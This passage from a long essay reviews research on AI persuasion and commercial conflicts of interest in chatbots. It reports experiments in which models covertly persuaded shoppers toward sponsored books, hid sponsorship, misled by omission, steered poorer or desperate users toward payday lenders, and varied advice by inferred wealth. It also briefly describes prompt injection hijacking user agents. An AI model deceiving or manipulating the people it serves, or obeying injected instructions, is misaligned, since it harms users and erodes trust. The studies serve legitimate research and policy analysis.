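Benn and Lazar reject Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's view that manipulation must be hidden, because people can know about their own weaknesses and still give in to them. But they say targeted advertising seldom works on any particular person, and usually affects only a small purchase when it does. They add that an attempt with little chance of success shows less disrespect than one that is certain to succeed, even if the unlikely attempt happens to work.

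This last claim is open to doubt. An owner who tries the same trick on ten million people, knowing it will work on about 50,000, can be confident of fooling somebody, even though each victim was unlikely to fall for it.

Benn and Lazar call the effect on the group *stochastic manipulation*. A made-up election shows how it works. One candidate leads by 5.02 million votes to 4.98 million, and the owner of a news feed shows all the leader's supporters a message that has a 1 in 200 chance of making each of them switch. If they decide independently, the expected number of switchers and its standard deviation, which measures the likely error, are

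$$np=5{,}020{,}000\times 0.005=25{,}100,\qquad \sqrt{np(1-p)}\approx 158 .$$

The leader now loses by about 4,994,900 to 5,005,100. The owner could be practically certain of changing the result, even though the message had almost no chance of changing any particular vote. Real elections are much less predictable, because voters talk to one another and rival campaigns reach the same people. But Benn and Lazar object to a few people having such means, whether or not they use them.

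Supporters of this view argue that even ineffective persuasion can harm democracy if people believe it works. Citizens who think an algorithm controls their opponents have little reason to debate them. The public also has to guess how well these methods work, while the companies that use them know.

The effects on individuals may also have grown since 2021. The Star's *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* (2025) reports that researchers tested 19 language models on nearly 80,000 people and found the models far more persuasive when told to focus on facts and information. In another study, chatbots were roughly ten times as effective at changing political opinions as television advertisements and other traditional media. People outside an experiment may not choose to spend ten minutes discussing politics with a chatbot. If they do, both the interactional and the structural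 complaints will be stronger than Benn and Lazar thought.

### Cheap arguments from a few firms

The philosopher Luciano Floridi warned in 2024 of "hypersuasion" by AI systems far more persuasive than people. In *Sophistry on steroids*, McKenna (2025) replies that there is reason to worry even if AI lacks superhuman skill. The experiments McKenna reviewed suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people, and somewhat more so when it had facts about its audience, such as their age and politics. McKenna also expected people's natural wariness to keep persuasion difficult. The newer studies cast some doubt on that expectation, but the main argument does not depend on it.

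McKenna considers a favourable case, in which owners use AI to give people genuine reasons for conclusions that the owners sincerely hold. Someone persuaded by those reasons is not being irrational. The danger is to the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments a society draws on in its debates. People need a fair sample from every side, and they depend on one another to supply it. A person takes days or weeks to write an argument and get it published, whereas a company with a language model can produce thousands in minutes. Very few companies can afford to build the leading models, so those few could decide which arguments most people meet, even if they all meant well.

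Automated persuasion can also help people with little power. A residents' group that could never have hired a speechwriter can ask a chatbot for objections to a new bypass. But when people in the town simply ask whether the bypass is a good idea, the model chooses the arguments for everyone who asks. The power McKenna fears lies mostly in the choices the model makes when users haven't asked it to argue a particular side.

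In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) predicted that persuasive power would shift towards those with money, data and AI expertise, and towards those least restrained by regulation. A political campaign that now needs volunteers to knock on doors could use AI to hold a personal conversation with every voter. They imagine a chatbot companion that asks its user what he thought of a debate and then casts doubt on one of the candidates. They warn that if most persuasion came from such systems, people's beliefs could come to depend on the very small group that runs them.

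The power that automated persuasion gives its owners is hard to disperse safely. Restricting persuasive AI to a few responsible companies or governments might prevent some misuse, but it would concentrate the power further. Releasing models freely would disperse the power, but it would also equip propagandists and make any restriction harder to enforce.

### Why a good owner is not enough

The baker who asks her assistant for a loan is better off if its owner is loyal. But if the owner is loyal only by choice, she depends on its goodwill and cannot easily tell when it stops being loyal. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that two parties who can deal with each other only through a self-interested go-between are subject to its *arbitrary power*. In a town where everyone finds a plumber through one app, the app's owner has this power over both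 the customers and the plumbers, however fair the current ranking is.

Users can lose influence over a technology even when it serves them well. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) compared the histories of several technologies that promised to act for their users. Spam filters made people's inboxes much better, but the organised capacity to challenge how filtering worked collapsed. Anyone who judged the filters only by their inbox would have missed this loss.

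Two philosophers have debated whether a personal AI adviser could avoid this problem by design. Matthieu Queloz objected that an adviser built around a user's own aspirations could still manipulate her where power is unequal, for example by telling her that she had felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, which she would find hard to dispute. Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that overwhelming evidence ought to be hard to resist, and that outsiders have almost no way to steer an adviser that takes in information only from its user. He grants, however, that making companies or states build it that way is a separate matter and that compliance is hard to verify, and the argument from power relies on both points.

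The argument is weaker against legally enforced loyalty, because an owner with fiduciary duties would answer to a court. But a duty owed to each user separately would still let the owner decide many things that affect everyone, such as whether plumbers should share the work at all. A fair process of the kind Gabriel and Keeling propose could cover those decisions too, if the owner had to follow its results. The third and fourth views would then largely agree.

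### Recommenders that belong to the user

Another remedy is to take the recommender away from the platform. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in a paper first titled *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*, argue that language models make this practical. A conventional recommender learns what a video is like from how crowds react to it, so it needs to record behaviour on a huge scale, and the company with the most users can make the best predictions. A language model can examine the item itself, so it relies less on this data. An earlier proposal to let outside companies rank a platform's posts largely stalled because platforms would not share their behavioural data.

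Suppose a woman tells her own agent that she wants local news, research on soil, fewer angry political posts and some opinions she disagrees with. The agent would work roughly as follows:

1. It writes her wishes down as a profile that she can read and correct.
2. It gathers possible items from websites, newsletters and the social networks she uses.
3. It compares each item with her profile and with a record of what she has already seen, so that she does not get a fifth article about the same drought.
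4. It shows her the best matches and explains its choices when she asks.

A platform that noticed a user clicking on angry posts might send her more of them, while the agent would follow the preference she endorses on reflection. Lazar and colleagues cite research in which written profiles performed about as well as an established method that learns from many people's ratings. They admit that a model's explanation of its choices may not entirely reflect how it made them. Because the agent has to know a lot about her, they insist that she have tight control over the profile.

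Sato (2026) built a partial version in *AgentRecommender* and tested it on data about films, music and household goods. The program starts with a list of the ten items that a simulated platform recommends beside the one the user is viewing. A language model picks a promising item, and the program opens its page and adds the items recommended there to the list. After eight rounds the list has up to 90 items, and the model chooses ten of them.

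Sato tried this for 100 users in each dataset. For a list of five films from before 1990 and five later ones, the program succeeded for 68% of users and the platform's own list for none. For an even split between cheap and expensive household goods, the program succeeded for 64% of users and the platform for 16%. A rival agent that only reordered the platform's ten suggestions did no better than the platform, so an agent needs to be able to look beyond the list it is given. The experiment measured whether the lists met the request, not whether real people liked them. The program also still relied on the platform's links and on a commercial model.

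### Who controls the user's agent

A person can own an agent without owning the model inside it. If the agent sends every question to a company's model, the company can slant the answers much as a platform could. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want capable open models that people can run on their own devices or in an encrypted private cloud. The developer could not secretly change a copy run this way, although any slant from the original training would remain.

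Kapoor and colleagues call the supply of open models unstable. Meta and Google are unlikely to welcome agents that draw revenue away from their platforms, and Chinese developers must follow their government's rules. By late 2026 the best open models were Chinese. Kapoor and colleagues propose publicly funded models and affordable computing power, which would reduce dependence on companies but could increase dependence on the state.

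Private ownership does not guarantee varied recommendations. If a million people each own a copy of the same model, the copies may all recommend the same plumber. Private ownership also protects only the user. In an interview with the AI company Imbue, Lazar worried that agents aligned only with their users would pursue those users' interests "and damn everybody else".

Someone also has to pay for user agents, and language models are more expensive to run than conventional recommenders, although Lazar and colleagues expect the gap to shrink. If users pay, poorer people may get worse agents, and if sponsors pay, the conflict of interest returns. Gamba and colleagues describe how this happened with Adblock Plus, a browser extension that blocked advertisements. In 2011 its owner, Eyeo, began to let through advertisements that met its standards for being unobtrusive, and charged larger advertisers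 for inclusion. Kapoor and colleagues concede that the makers of user agents might make a similar change.

A sponsor does not have to buy the agent's maker if it can influence the agent directly. It could hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads, a technique called *prompt injection*. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that no current model is immune, and that a hijacked agent would have a detailed profile of its user. They think this threat is serious but not clearly worse than the manipulation people already face. That comparison seems to understate the threat from an agent that can spend its user's money, though it seems fairer for one that only recommends articles.

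Platforms can also obstruct agents without banning them. In 2019 Google announced a change to how Chrome extensions work. Ad blockers had been able to inspect and stop each request as it happened, but the new system made them submit a limited set of rules in advance. Google, a major seller of advertising, gave security and speed as its reasons. Developers disagree about how much blocking suffered, and anyone who wants the older method can switch to Firefox. *Delegation Rights* (2026) observes that the same restriction on users' agents can both protect safety and shut out competitors, so its effects alone may not reveal why a platform imposed it.

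The technical rules for AI agents are still new enough to change. Many agents connect to other services through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024 and later donated to a foundation. Gamba and colleagues report that platform providers make up its governing board and that user organisations have no formal standing on it. Even an agent that belonged entirely to its user might be able to do only what those companies had agreed to allow.

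### Competition and ordinary regulation

A defender of the present system can reply that owners already answer to customers, rivals and courts. If the baker dislikes her assistant, she can choose another, perhaps one without advertisements. Newspapers and broadcasters have long influenced millions of people, and democracies have limited their power without giving every reader their own newspaper. Firefox is a small example of competition preserving an option that the largest browser restricted.

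Competition works best on faults that customers can see. Most of the shoppers the chatbot steered in the e-book experiment noticed no bias, so they would have had no reason to switch. The baker would also lose eight months of accumulated knowledge about her business if she left. Kapoor and colleagues suggest applying data portability rules so that users can take such information with them, which would make the threat of leaving more credible. Benn and Lazar are more doubtful about competition. They fear that smaller firms would compete for people's attention by lowering their standards, and think that only very large companies can currently enforce common standards.

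Ordinary law has gaps too, but legislators can close some of them. Burtell and Woodside point out that American regulators do not evaluate vague boasts such as "this is the best product ever", presumably because customers discount them from an advertiser. People may take the same words seriously from an assistant they trust. A regulator could hold assistants to a stricter standard without redesigning the whole industry. The European Union already prohibits some forms of AI manipulation, although Kapoor and colleagues thought a comparable federal law highly unlikely in the United States.

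Benn and Lazar's deeper worry about regulation is that any authority strong enough to control these companies would itself be powerful. They think that giving governments the companies' access to people's digital lives would be even worse than leaving it where it is, and they offer no solution. But a regulator does not need to hold everyone's data or run the recommenders itself. Gamba and colleagues found that automated financial advisers remained more open to challenge than spam filters, partly because the US Securities and Exchange Commission has formal procedures for contesting its rules. Such an agency could require owners to publish how strongly their systems sway people, which the public now has to guess.

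## Whether disclosure lets people protect their own interests

Suppose the baker's assistant tells her that its owner earns $600 if she borrows from the online lender. She can then give its praise of that lender less weight and look at other loans. The permissive view depends on people being able to do this. The principles of 1999 let owners profit from persuasion but generally require them to reveal their motives and methods. This is fair if users who know about a conflict of interest can protect their own interests.

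The other three positions expect less from disclosure. Lange would have the owner tell the baker about the fee and also refuse it, because the baker may know about the fee and still be unable to judge the advice. Disclosure doesn't help the credit union that loses her business, and it leaves the owner in control of how the assistant behaves.

To protect herself, the baker has to notice the disclosure, work out which parts of the advice the fee may have affected, and guess by how much. She would be wrong to reject every sponsored loan, because the sponsor's offer is sometimes the best. Several experiments have tested how well people make these judgments.

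### The e-book experiment

The most direct test is the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. The 2,012 participants were Americans who regularly read e-books and expected to receive the one they chose. The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average as good a match for shoppers as the others. Shoppers who corrected perfectly for the sponsorship would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

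| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Kept the book rather than take $1 | Kept it after learning about the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books moved up | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chatbot showing the sponsored book first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
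| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The researchers ran the first three conditions in January 2026 and the other two in February. Each chatbot user talked to one of five leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Results did not differ significantly between the models, or between the neutral chatbot and the search page.

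In the labelled condition, people read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and the word "Sponsored" appeared beside the promoted books. Even so, 55.5% chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2% in the unlabelled condition. The difference was not statistically significant, but the labels may still have had an effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The researchers had recruited enough people to detect an effect of about ten points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. The two groups were also recruited a few weeks apart and may have differed in other ways.

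Even so, the labels left most of the chatbot's influence in place. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share of sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points compared with neutral descriptions. The labels removed 5.7 of those points, or 17%. If the true effect were at the most favourable end of the interval, they would have removed 44%.

### Why the labels did so little

Even with the warning and the labels, only 39.9% of people said they had noticed any bias. Among those who did, an average of 87% of the books they named as favoured were sponsored, compared with 80% when there were no labels. Salvi and colleagues also calculated a combined score that counts everyone who noticed no bias as zero. It was 35.1% with labels, 17.9% without them, 9.5% when the chatbot was hiding its aim, and below 4% on the search page and with the neutral chatbot.

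The survey questions were about bias, so these figures do not measure how many people saw the labels. A shopper could see "Sponsored" beside a novel and still believe the chatbot had described it fairly. Salvi and colleagues suspect this happened often, since the label marked a product as sponsored but did not show that the chatbot was arguing for it.

The labels also marked only one of the books whose descriptions the chatbot slanted. The two tactics most strongly associated with a sponsored choice were giving the other books warnings and flat descriptions. A shopper who distrusts the chatbot's praise for the labelled book has no obvious reason to distrust its warning that an unsponsored thriller starts slowly. The evidence about tactics is only correlational, because the models chose what to say in response to each shopper. When sponsored books were labelled, the models still used much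 the same tactics, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Persuasion was less effective when the model had to hide it. A model that had to avoid suspicion wrote descriptions of more similar length and disparaged the rival books less, and 40.7% of its users chose a sponsored book. In the same study, a labelled chatbot with no limit on how hard it could push achieved 55.5%, a significant difference. A sponsor would therefore have gained more from labelling the chatbot and letting it persuade openly than from concealing the persuasion. A law that required only a label might even lead some owners to use more aggressive persuasion, because they would no longer need to hide it.

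### Whether the shoppers were worse off

After choosing, participants could keep their book or trade it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people, because those talked into a book they did not want would readily have taken the dollar.

That conclusion seems too strong. The books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet most people in every condition preferred the dollar, so few can have cared much about their choice. Someone may also like a book enough to keep it even though they would have liked another one more. The experiment did not compare the book each person chose with the one they would have chosen from neutral descriptions, so it did not measure how much the persuasion harmed shoppers. A defender of the permissive view can fairly reply that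 the persuasion may not have harmed them at all. That reply would be harder to make about the baker, for whom the wrong loan costs $2,800.

The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share who kept their book hardly changed on the search page, but it fell by about five points in all three groups that had faced persuasion. Among people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot without labels, 26 of the roughly 150 who had first kept their book now took the money, while five switched the other way.

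The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and the labels. If the warning and labels had already given shoppers everything they needed to know, the later explanation should have changed fewer minds. But the explanation also described the study as about manipulation by AI, and some people may have reacted to that.

### What the unsponsored books lost

The effect on rival books is much clearer. Unsponsored books received 77.6% of choices on the search page but only half that, 38.8%, when the chatbot was persuading. The researchers had assigned sponsorship at random, so the quality of the books cannot explain the drop. With labels, the unsponsored books' share was 44.5%, still far below their share on the search page.

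The loss gives authors a strong reason to pay. Consider a chatbot that shows five books, one of them sponsored. With neutral descriptions, each unsponsored book has an 18.3% chance of being chosen. When the chatbot persuades, that falls to 9.7%, while the sponsored book's chance is 61.2%. An author who earns $2 a copy would gain up to

$$2\times(0.612-0.097)=\$1.03$$

each time the chatbot promoted her book instead of a rival's. Real shoppers often leave without buying, so the true figure would be lower. But if authors bid against one another for the place, most of the gain will go to the owner, and those who cannot afford to bid will lose readers however good their books are.

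Disclosing sponsorship to shoppers does little to help unsponsored authors. An author does not see the conversation in which the chatbot gave her novel only lukewarm praise, so she cannot complain about it. Losing customers to a competitor who advertises is a normal part of trade, but the advertisement doesn't usually come from a shop assistant whom the customer has asked to compare the two products.

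### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

Participants in the e-book experiment knew that they were shopping. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied 179 people who used a chatbot for other tasks, such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter, and who did not know that the study was about advertising. The researchers built the chatbot to look like ChatGPT. It inferred each user's interests and personality from the conversation, picked a related product and worked it into the answer.

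Some participants saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and 58 saw advertisements labelled with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of every answer that contained them. The link opened an explanation of the advertisement and the profile behind it. About half of the 58 did not notice the link, and at most four clicked on it. *Ads That Talk Back*, a later account of the study, reports that 51.7% noticed the link and only two clicked on it.

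Many people saw the brand names without recognising them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned LinkedIn and Coursera because they were popular and trustworthy, and some mistook advertisers' links for references. Among users of GPT-4o, the more capable of the two models, those who saw unlabelled advertisements rated the chatbot as more helpful and credible than those who saw none. Ratings were lower when the advertisements were labelled with the link. Each group had only about 30 people, so chance may account for part of these differences.

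The link made people more wary, but wariness is of limited use to someone who doesn't know which part of an answer to distrust. In one case, the chatbot added a sentence praising the design service Canva to a teacher's cover letter. A link in the corner would tell her that the answer contained advertising, but she would still have to find the sentence and remove it before applying for the job.

About 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising, far more than clicked on the link. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest building explanations and controls into the conversation. This fits how people use chatbots, but it would work only if the chatbot answered truthfully. One participant complained that it had denied being paid to advertise.

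### Telling people what the persuader is trying to do

A disclosure could describe the persuasion itself. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a disclosure in July 2026 with 1,500 British adults. Each person talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for one of 60 government policies and to hide that aim. One group saw no disclosure, and another saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its purpose.

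Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any disclosure, and by 13.1 points with the AI label. The label failed to reduce persuasion even though nearly everyone in that group remembered it afterwards. It gave them no new information, since at least 98% of people in every group, including the one with no label, realised that they had been talking to an AI.

Showing people the instructions cut the rise to 6.3 points. Those who saw them argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, so campaigns have a reason to avoid this kind of disclosure unless the law requires it.

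This is the best evidence that disclosure can work, though about half of the persuasive effect remained. The study measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether those opinions became better founded. The chatbot relied on facts and evidence, so some people who resisted it may have rejected good arguments. Encouragingly, people who saw the instructions wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no disclosure, so they did not just stop listening.

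A shop could adapt the idea by telling customers that it has instructed its assistant to make some books sound better than others. This would also warn them about the descriptions of the unsponsored books. None of these experiments tested such a notice on shoppers, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the effect might fade as people got used to the notices. They add that an owner could describe its aims misleadingly, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

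Even a full account of how an assistant describes products could miss part of a sponsor's influence. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) examines the questions an assistant asks before it recommends anything. If a sponsor's laptop has a long battery life but is heavy, the assistant can ask how much the customer cares about battery life and never mention weight. In Li's simulation with artificial shoppers, a mild instruction to favour the sponsor changed nothing, but sponsored choices rose by 30 percentage points when the assistant was explicitly told to ask about the sponsor's advantage and leave out its rival's. The part of the system that made the recommendation had no information about which product was sponsored. The simulation was small and used made-up products, so it shows that this influence is possible but doesn't establish how common it is.

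People can protect themselves better if they also know what to do. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for a table defeats sponsored recommendations in twelve models. This makes sense because a table that gives the same facts about every product leaves less room for flat descriptions and selective warnings. But a shopper has to suspect a slant before she thinks to ask, and the model's owner could tell it to choose columns that suit the sponsor.

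### What disclosure law requires

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Its 2015 policy statement on advertising formats treats an advertisement as deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about whether it is an advertisement. Any disclosure needed to prevent this must be clear and prominent. A shop that copied the unlabelled persuasive chatbot would probably break this rule. One that copied the labelled version would have a much better defence, although its chatbot would be almost as persuasive.

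The European Union has more specific rules. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires traders who show search results to clearly disclose paid advertisements and payments for a higher ranking. Sites that let people search among different sellers' products must also explain the main factors behind the ranking. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to identify each advertisement, name who it is for and who paid for it, and give the main reasons a user is seeing it. A chatbot that writes its own answers does not clearly count as an online platform.

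Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study suggests that this will do little to protect users from persuasion, though it may help where people could mistake a machine for a person. They consider the EU's rules on political advertising a better model. Those rules require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they used any personal data for targeting, but do not cover chatbots.

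The European Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) announced a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act in November. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and prohibit all traders, not only online platforms, from using interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

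The proposed Digital Fairness Act would also make human influencers mark every paid message as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". Tang and colleagues argue that advertising by chatbots is more like influencer marketing than ordinary online advertising. But the proposal's definition of an influencer covers traders who use their popularity with an audience, which does not obviously describe a chatbot. The headline of Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* lists AI shopping agents among the things the proposal would regulate. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how well it would protect people who use AI agents.

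*Position* (2026) proposes a label better suited to AI answers. It would mark an answer when the sources behind it have a commercial connection, such as a link that earns someone a commission. The paper warns that too many labels can backfire and recommends testing their wording and placement first. Such labels would miss a slant that comes from the instructions of the AI system's owner. Software may not catch it either. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that programs can reliably detect advertisements inserted into generated text, but that this has not been shown for subtler framing.

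Some labels may still be useful despite these results. If OpenAI's advertisements really don't affect the wording of ChatGPT's answers, a label can show users exactly which part to distrust. The closest comparison in the e-book experiment is the neutral chatbot, whose users chose sponsored books only slightly more often than chance.

When the same model compares products and promotes one of them, a label is not enough. Salvi and colleagues suggest requiring companies to separate recommendations from commercial aims, letting independent auditors inspect models' instructions, or restricting shopping assistants' persuasive techniques. A ban on taking money to talk down rival products would be a modest start. It would not depend on shoppers noticing anything and would also protect the unsponsored authors.

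## Whom AI systems favour when user and company interests conflict

People often miss a slant in a chatbot's advice, so it matters whether the chatbot slants it at all. In the e-book experiment, the researchers told the models to persuade. In practice, a chatbot's owner might only hint that it wants to sell more of a sponsor's product, and developers also train language models to be helpful and honest. Wu and colleagues tested how 23 models responded to such a hint.

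### What people expect of an answer

The tests build on the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that conversation depends on each side assuming that the other is cooperating. Grice set out four rules, or *maxims*, that a cooperative speaker follows:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the other person needs, and no more.
- **Quality:** say only what you believe and have evidence for.
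- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear and orderly.

Listeners rely on these rules to fill in what a speaker leaves out. If a driver says she has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner, she assumes the garage is open. A traveller who asks for a flight and hears about one for $1,350 will assume that the assistant didn't know of a similar one for $600. If the assistant did know, it can mislead the traveller by leaving out the cheaper flight, even if everything it says is true.

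Wu and colleagues examine seven ways a company's interests might lead an assistant to break the rules. The assistant might recommend a more expensive sponsored product, or interrupt a purchase to suggest a sponsored alternative. It might then praise the alternative without good reason, leave out its price, or fail to say that it is sponsored. It might also advertise a service the user doesn't need, or recommend one likely to harm them. Interrupting a purchase breaks the rule of quantity because the user didn't ask for alternatives, and unfounded praise breaks the rule of quality.

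### Booking a flight to Mumbai

In the main test, a customer of an imaginary booking site wants to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The model is given two economy flights at similar times, a sponsor's for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $699. On average, the sponsored flight costs more than twice as much, a difference of about $750, though Wu and colleagues call it almost twice as expensive. They ran 100 trials for every combination of model, apparent wealth of the customer, and whether the model reasoned before answering.

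Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, though Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) gives the number as 15.

In a second test, the customer asked for the cheaper flight by name. A third test cast the model as a general assistant and told it to promote certain sponsors "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". For users who wanted help with a maths problem, the sponsors were study services. For users who were short of money, they were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. The table gives the results for four leading models. A range means the rate varied with the customer's apparent wealth or with whether the model used reasoning.

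| What the assistant did | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| Brought up the sponsored flight when the customer had chosen another | 100% | 81–94% | 66–93% | 56–90% |
| Described it more favourably than the chosen flight* | 93–97% | 18–51% | 3–34% | 0–4% |
| Left out its price* | 0% | 0–9% | 0% | 0% |
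| Did not disclose the sponsorship* | 35–38% | 81–99% | 65–74% | 95–100% |
| Advertised a study service after solving the maths problem | 47% | 0% | 39% | 25% |
| Suggested a payday lender | 60% or more | 60% or more | 60% or more | 0–1% |

*As a share of the answers that brought up the sponsored flight.

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight. The models' answers misled customers mostly by omission. Across all the models, 65% of the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship, and 21% left out the price. Claude 4.5 Opus did best on most of the tests, but its answers hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship.

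The loan results are the most troubling. Nine of the ten models in this test suggested a payday lender in at least 60% of their answers. Some of the users needed money for a younger brother's insulin, and others had just gambled away their savings.

### Whether the models were only following instructions

View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* argues that the experiment shows only that language models follow instructions, and that this is good for safety. The post also criticises the researchers for treating the cheapest flight as the best one.

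The first objection is partly right, because the booking site wrote the instruction and deserves most of the blame. But it doesn't explain why some models included the lenders. The assistant was told to promote sponsors only when the user would benefit, and somebody who has gambled away his savings doesn't benefit from an expensive loan. A model that followed the instruction carefully would have left the lenders out, as Claude 4.5 Opus did.

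Models don't always follow instructions that favour the user. Wu and colleagues told some models to act only in the customer's best interests. Most then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but many still recommended it some of the time. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. An owner who sincerely instructs an assistant to put users first therefore still has to test whether it does.

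Reasoning helped some customers and hurt others. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight 28% of the time on average, but almost never when it reasoned first. Across all the models, reasoning raised the rate of sponsored recommendations by 17.5 percentage points for customers who seemed well off and lowered it by 9 points for those who seemed poor, though the average decrease was not statistically significant.

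Clear instructions from the customer worked much better. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiment with ten other models and tried adding a sentence to the customer's message. Asking for a neutral comparison table, and then for the cheapest acceptable flight, cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table cut them to 2.4%, so most of the improvement probably came from telling the model how to choose. Such an instruction is useful for buying a plane ticket, where people know what they want, but much less useful for someone who needs advice because she doesn't know how to choose.

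### Why richer customers got worse advice

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. A line about each customer suggested their wealth, for example by describing them as a neurosurgeon or a full-time fast-food worker.

The customers also had different reasons to travel. Those who seemed well off were going to a concert or on holiday, for example, while those who seemed poor had to deal with a family problem or an urgent call from a landlord. The models may have been responding partly to the urgency of the trip.

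Tests that stated the customer's wealth outright suggest that money matters too. Wu and colleagues analysed these tests with a formula for the probability that a model recommends the sponsored flight:

$$P(\text{sponsored})=\sigma\left(\alpha+\beta\,\frac{c_n-c_s}{w}+\gamma\,r\,c_s\right)$$

Here $c_s$ and $c_n$ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, $w$ is the customer's wealth and $r$ is the site's commission rate. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The parameter $\alpha$ is a model's basic inclination to recommend the sponsor, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ measure how much it responds to the customer's loss and the site's gain. Most models responded to the customer's loss, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. *Just Ask for a Table* found the same pattern in an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model recommended the sponsored flight to at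 most 15% of customers with $500 and at least 88% of those with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the recommendation rate by at most seven percentage points.

Recommending the expensive flight less often to poorer customers could be called considerate, because an extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000 but less than 0.4% for someone with $200,000. The pattern might also have a commercial reason, since customers won't buy a flight they can't afford. The models still recommended the expensive flight 21.4% of the time to customers who could afford only the cheaper one. It is hard to call them considerate when that rate was 31.5% for customers who could afford neither flight.

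The gap is also much too small to make up for the difference in wealth. If everyone followed the advice, the better-off customers would overpay by an average of $481, or 0.24% of their $200,000, and the poorer ones by $365, or 7.3% of their $5,000. For both groups to overpay by the same share of their wealth, the models would have to recommend the sponsored flight to only 1.6% of the poorer customers.

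Defenders of the permissive view can point out that shops have long shown their most expensive watches to well-dressed customers. They don't generally object to a different pitch for the rich, but they would object to the hidden sponsorship and to recommending a fare the customer plainly can't afford.

A loyal adviser could consider a client's wealth only where it affects what the client wants. Richer travellers may be happy to pay more for Emirates than for British Airways, as View from the Wing suggests, but the models favoured whichever airline had paid. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random, so Emirates was as likely to be a sponsor as British Airways. A lawyer may not pad a surgeon's bill because the surgeon can afford it, and by the same standard of loyalty both groups of travellers have been wronged.

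People who want recommendations shared fairly might welcome some extra protection for the poor. They could even accept higher costs for the rich if the money paid for poorer people's access, as when a clinic charges patients by income. But a clinic publishes its scale of fees. Here the extra money goes to the airline and the booking site, and the cheaper airline loses customers in both groups.

Critics of owners' power would object that, without people's knowledge, a company is guessing their class from a few words and deciding how honest its advice to them will be. Wu and colleagues worry that people may have to pretend to be richer or poorer to get a better deal from a chatbot. Shopping agents could make this worse. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) argue that sellers can infer things from how people describe themselves to their agents.

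The difference in treatment is therefore discriminatory, even though it usually favours the poor. When Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3 Next reasoned first, however, they interrupted a purchase with the sponsored flight more than half the time for poorer customers but only 31% of the time for richer ones, which would be hard to defend under any of the four positions. In the main test, the remedy is to stop favouring the sponsor, because a loyal assistant would recommend the cheaper of two similar flights to both the surgeon and the fast-food worker.

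### Tests of newer models

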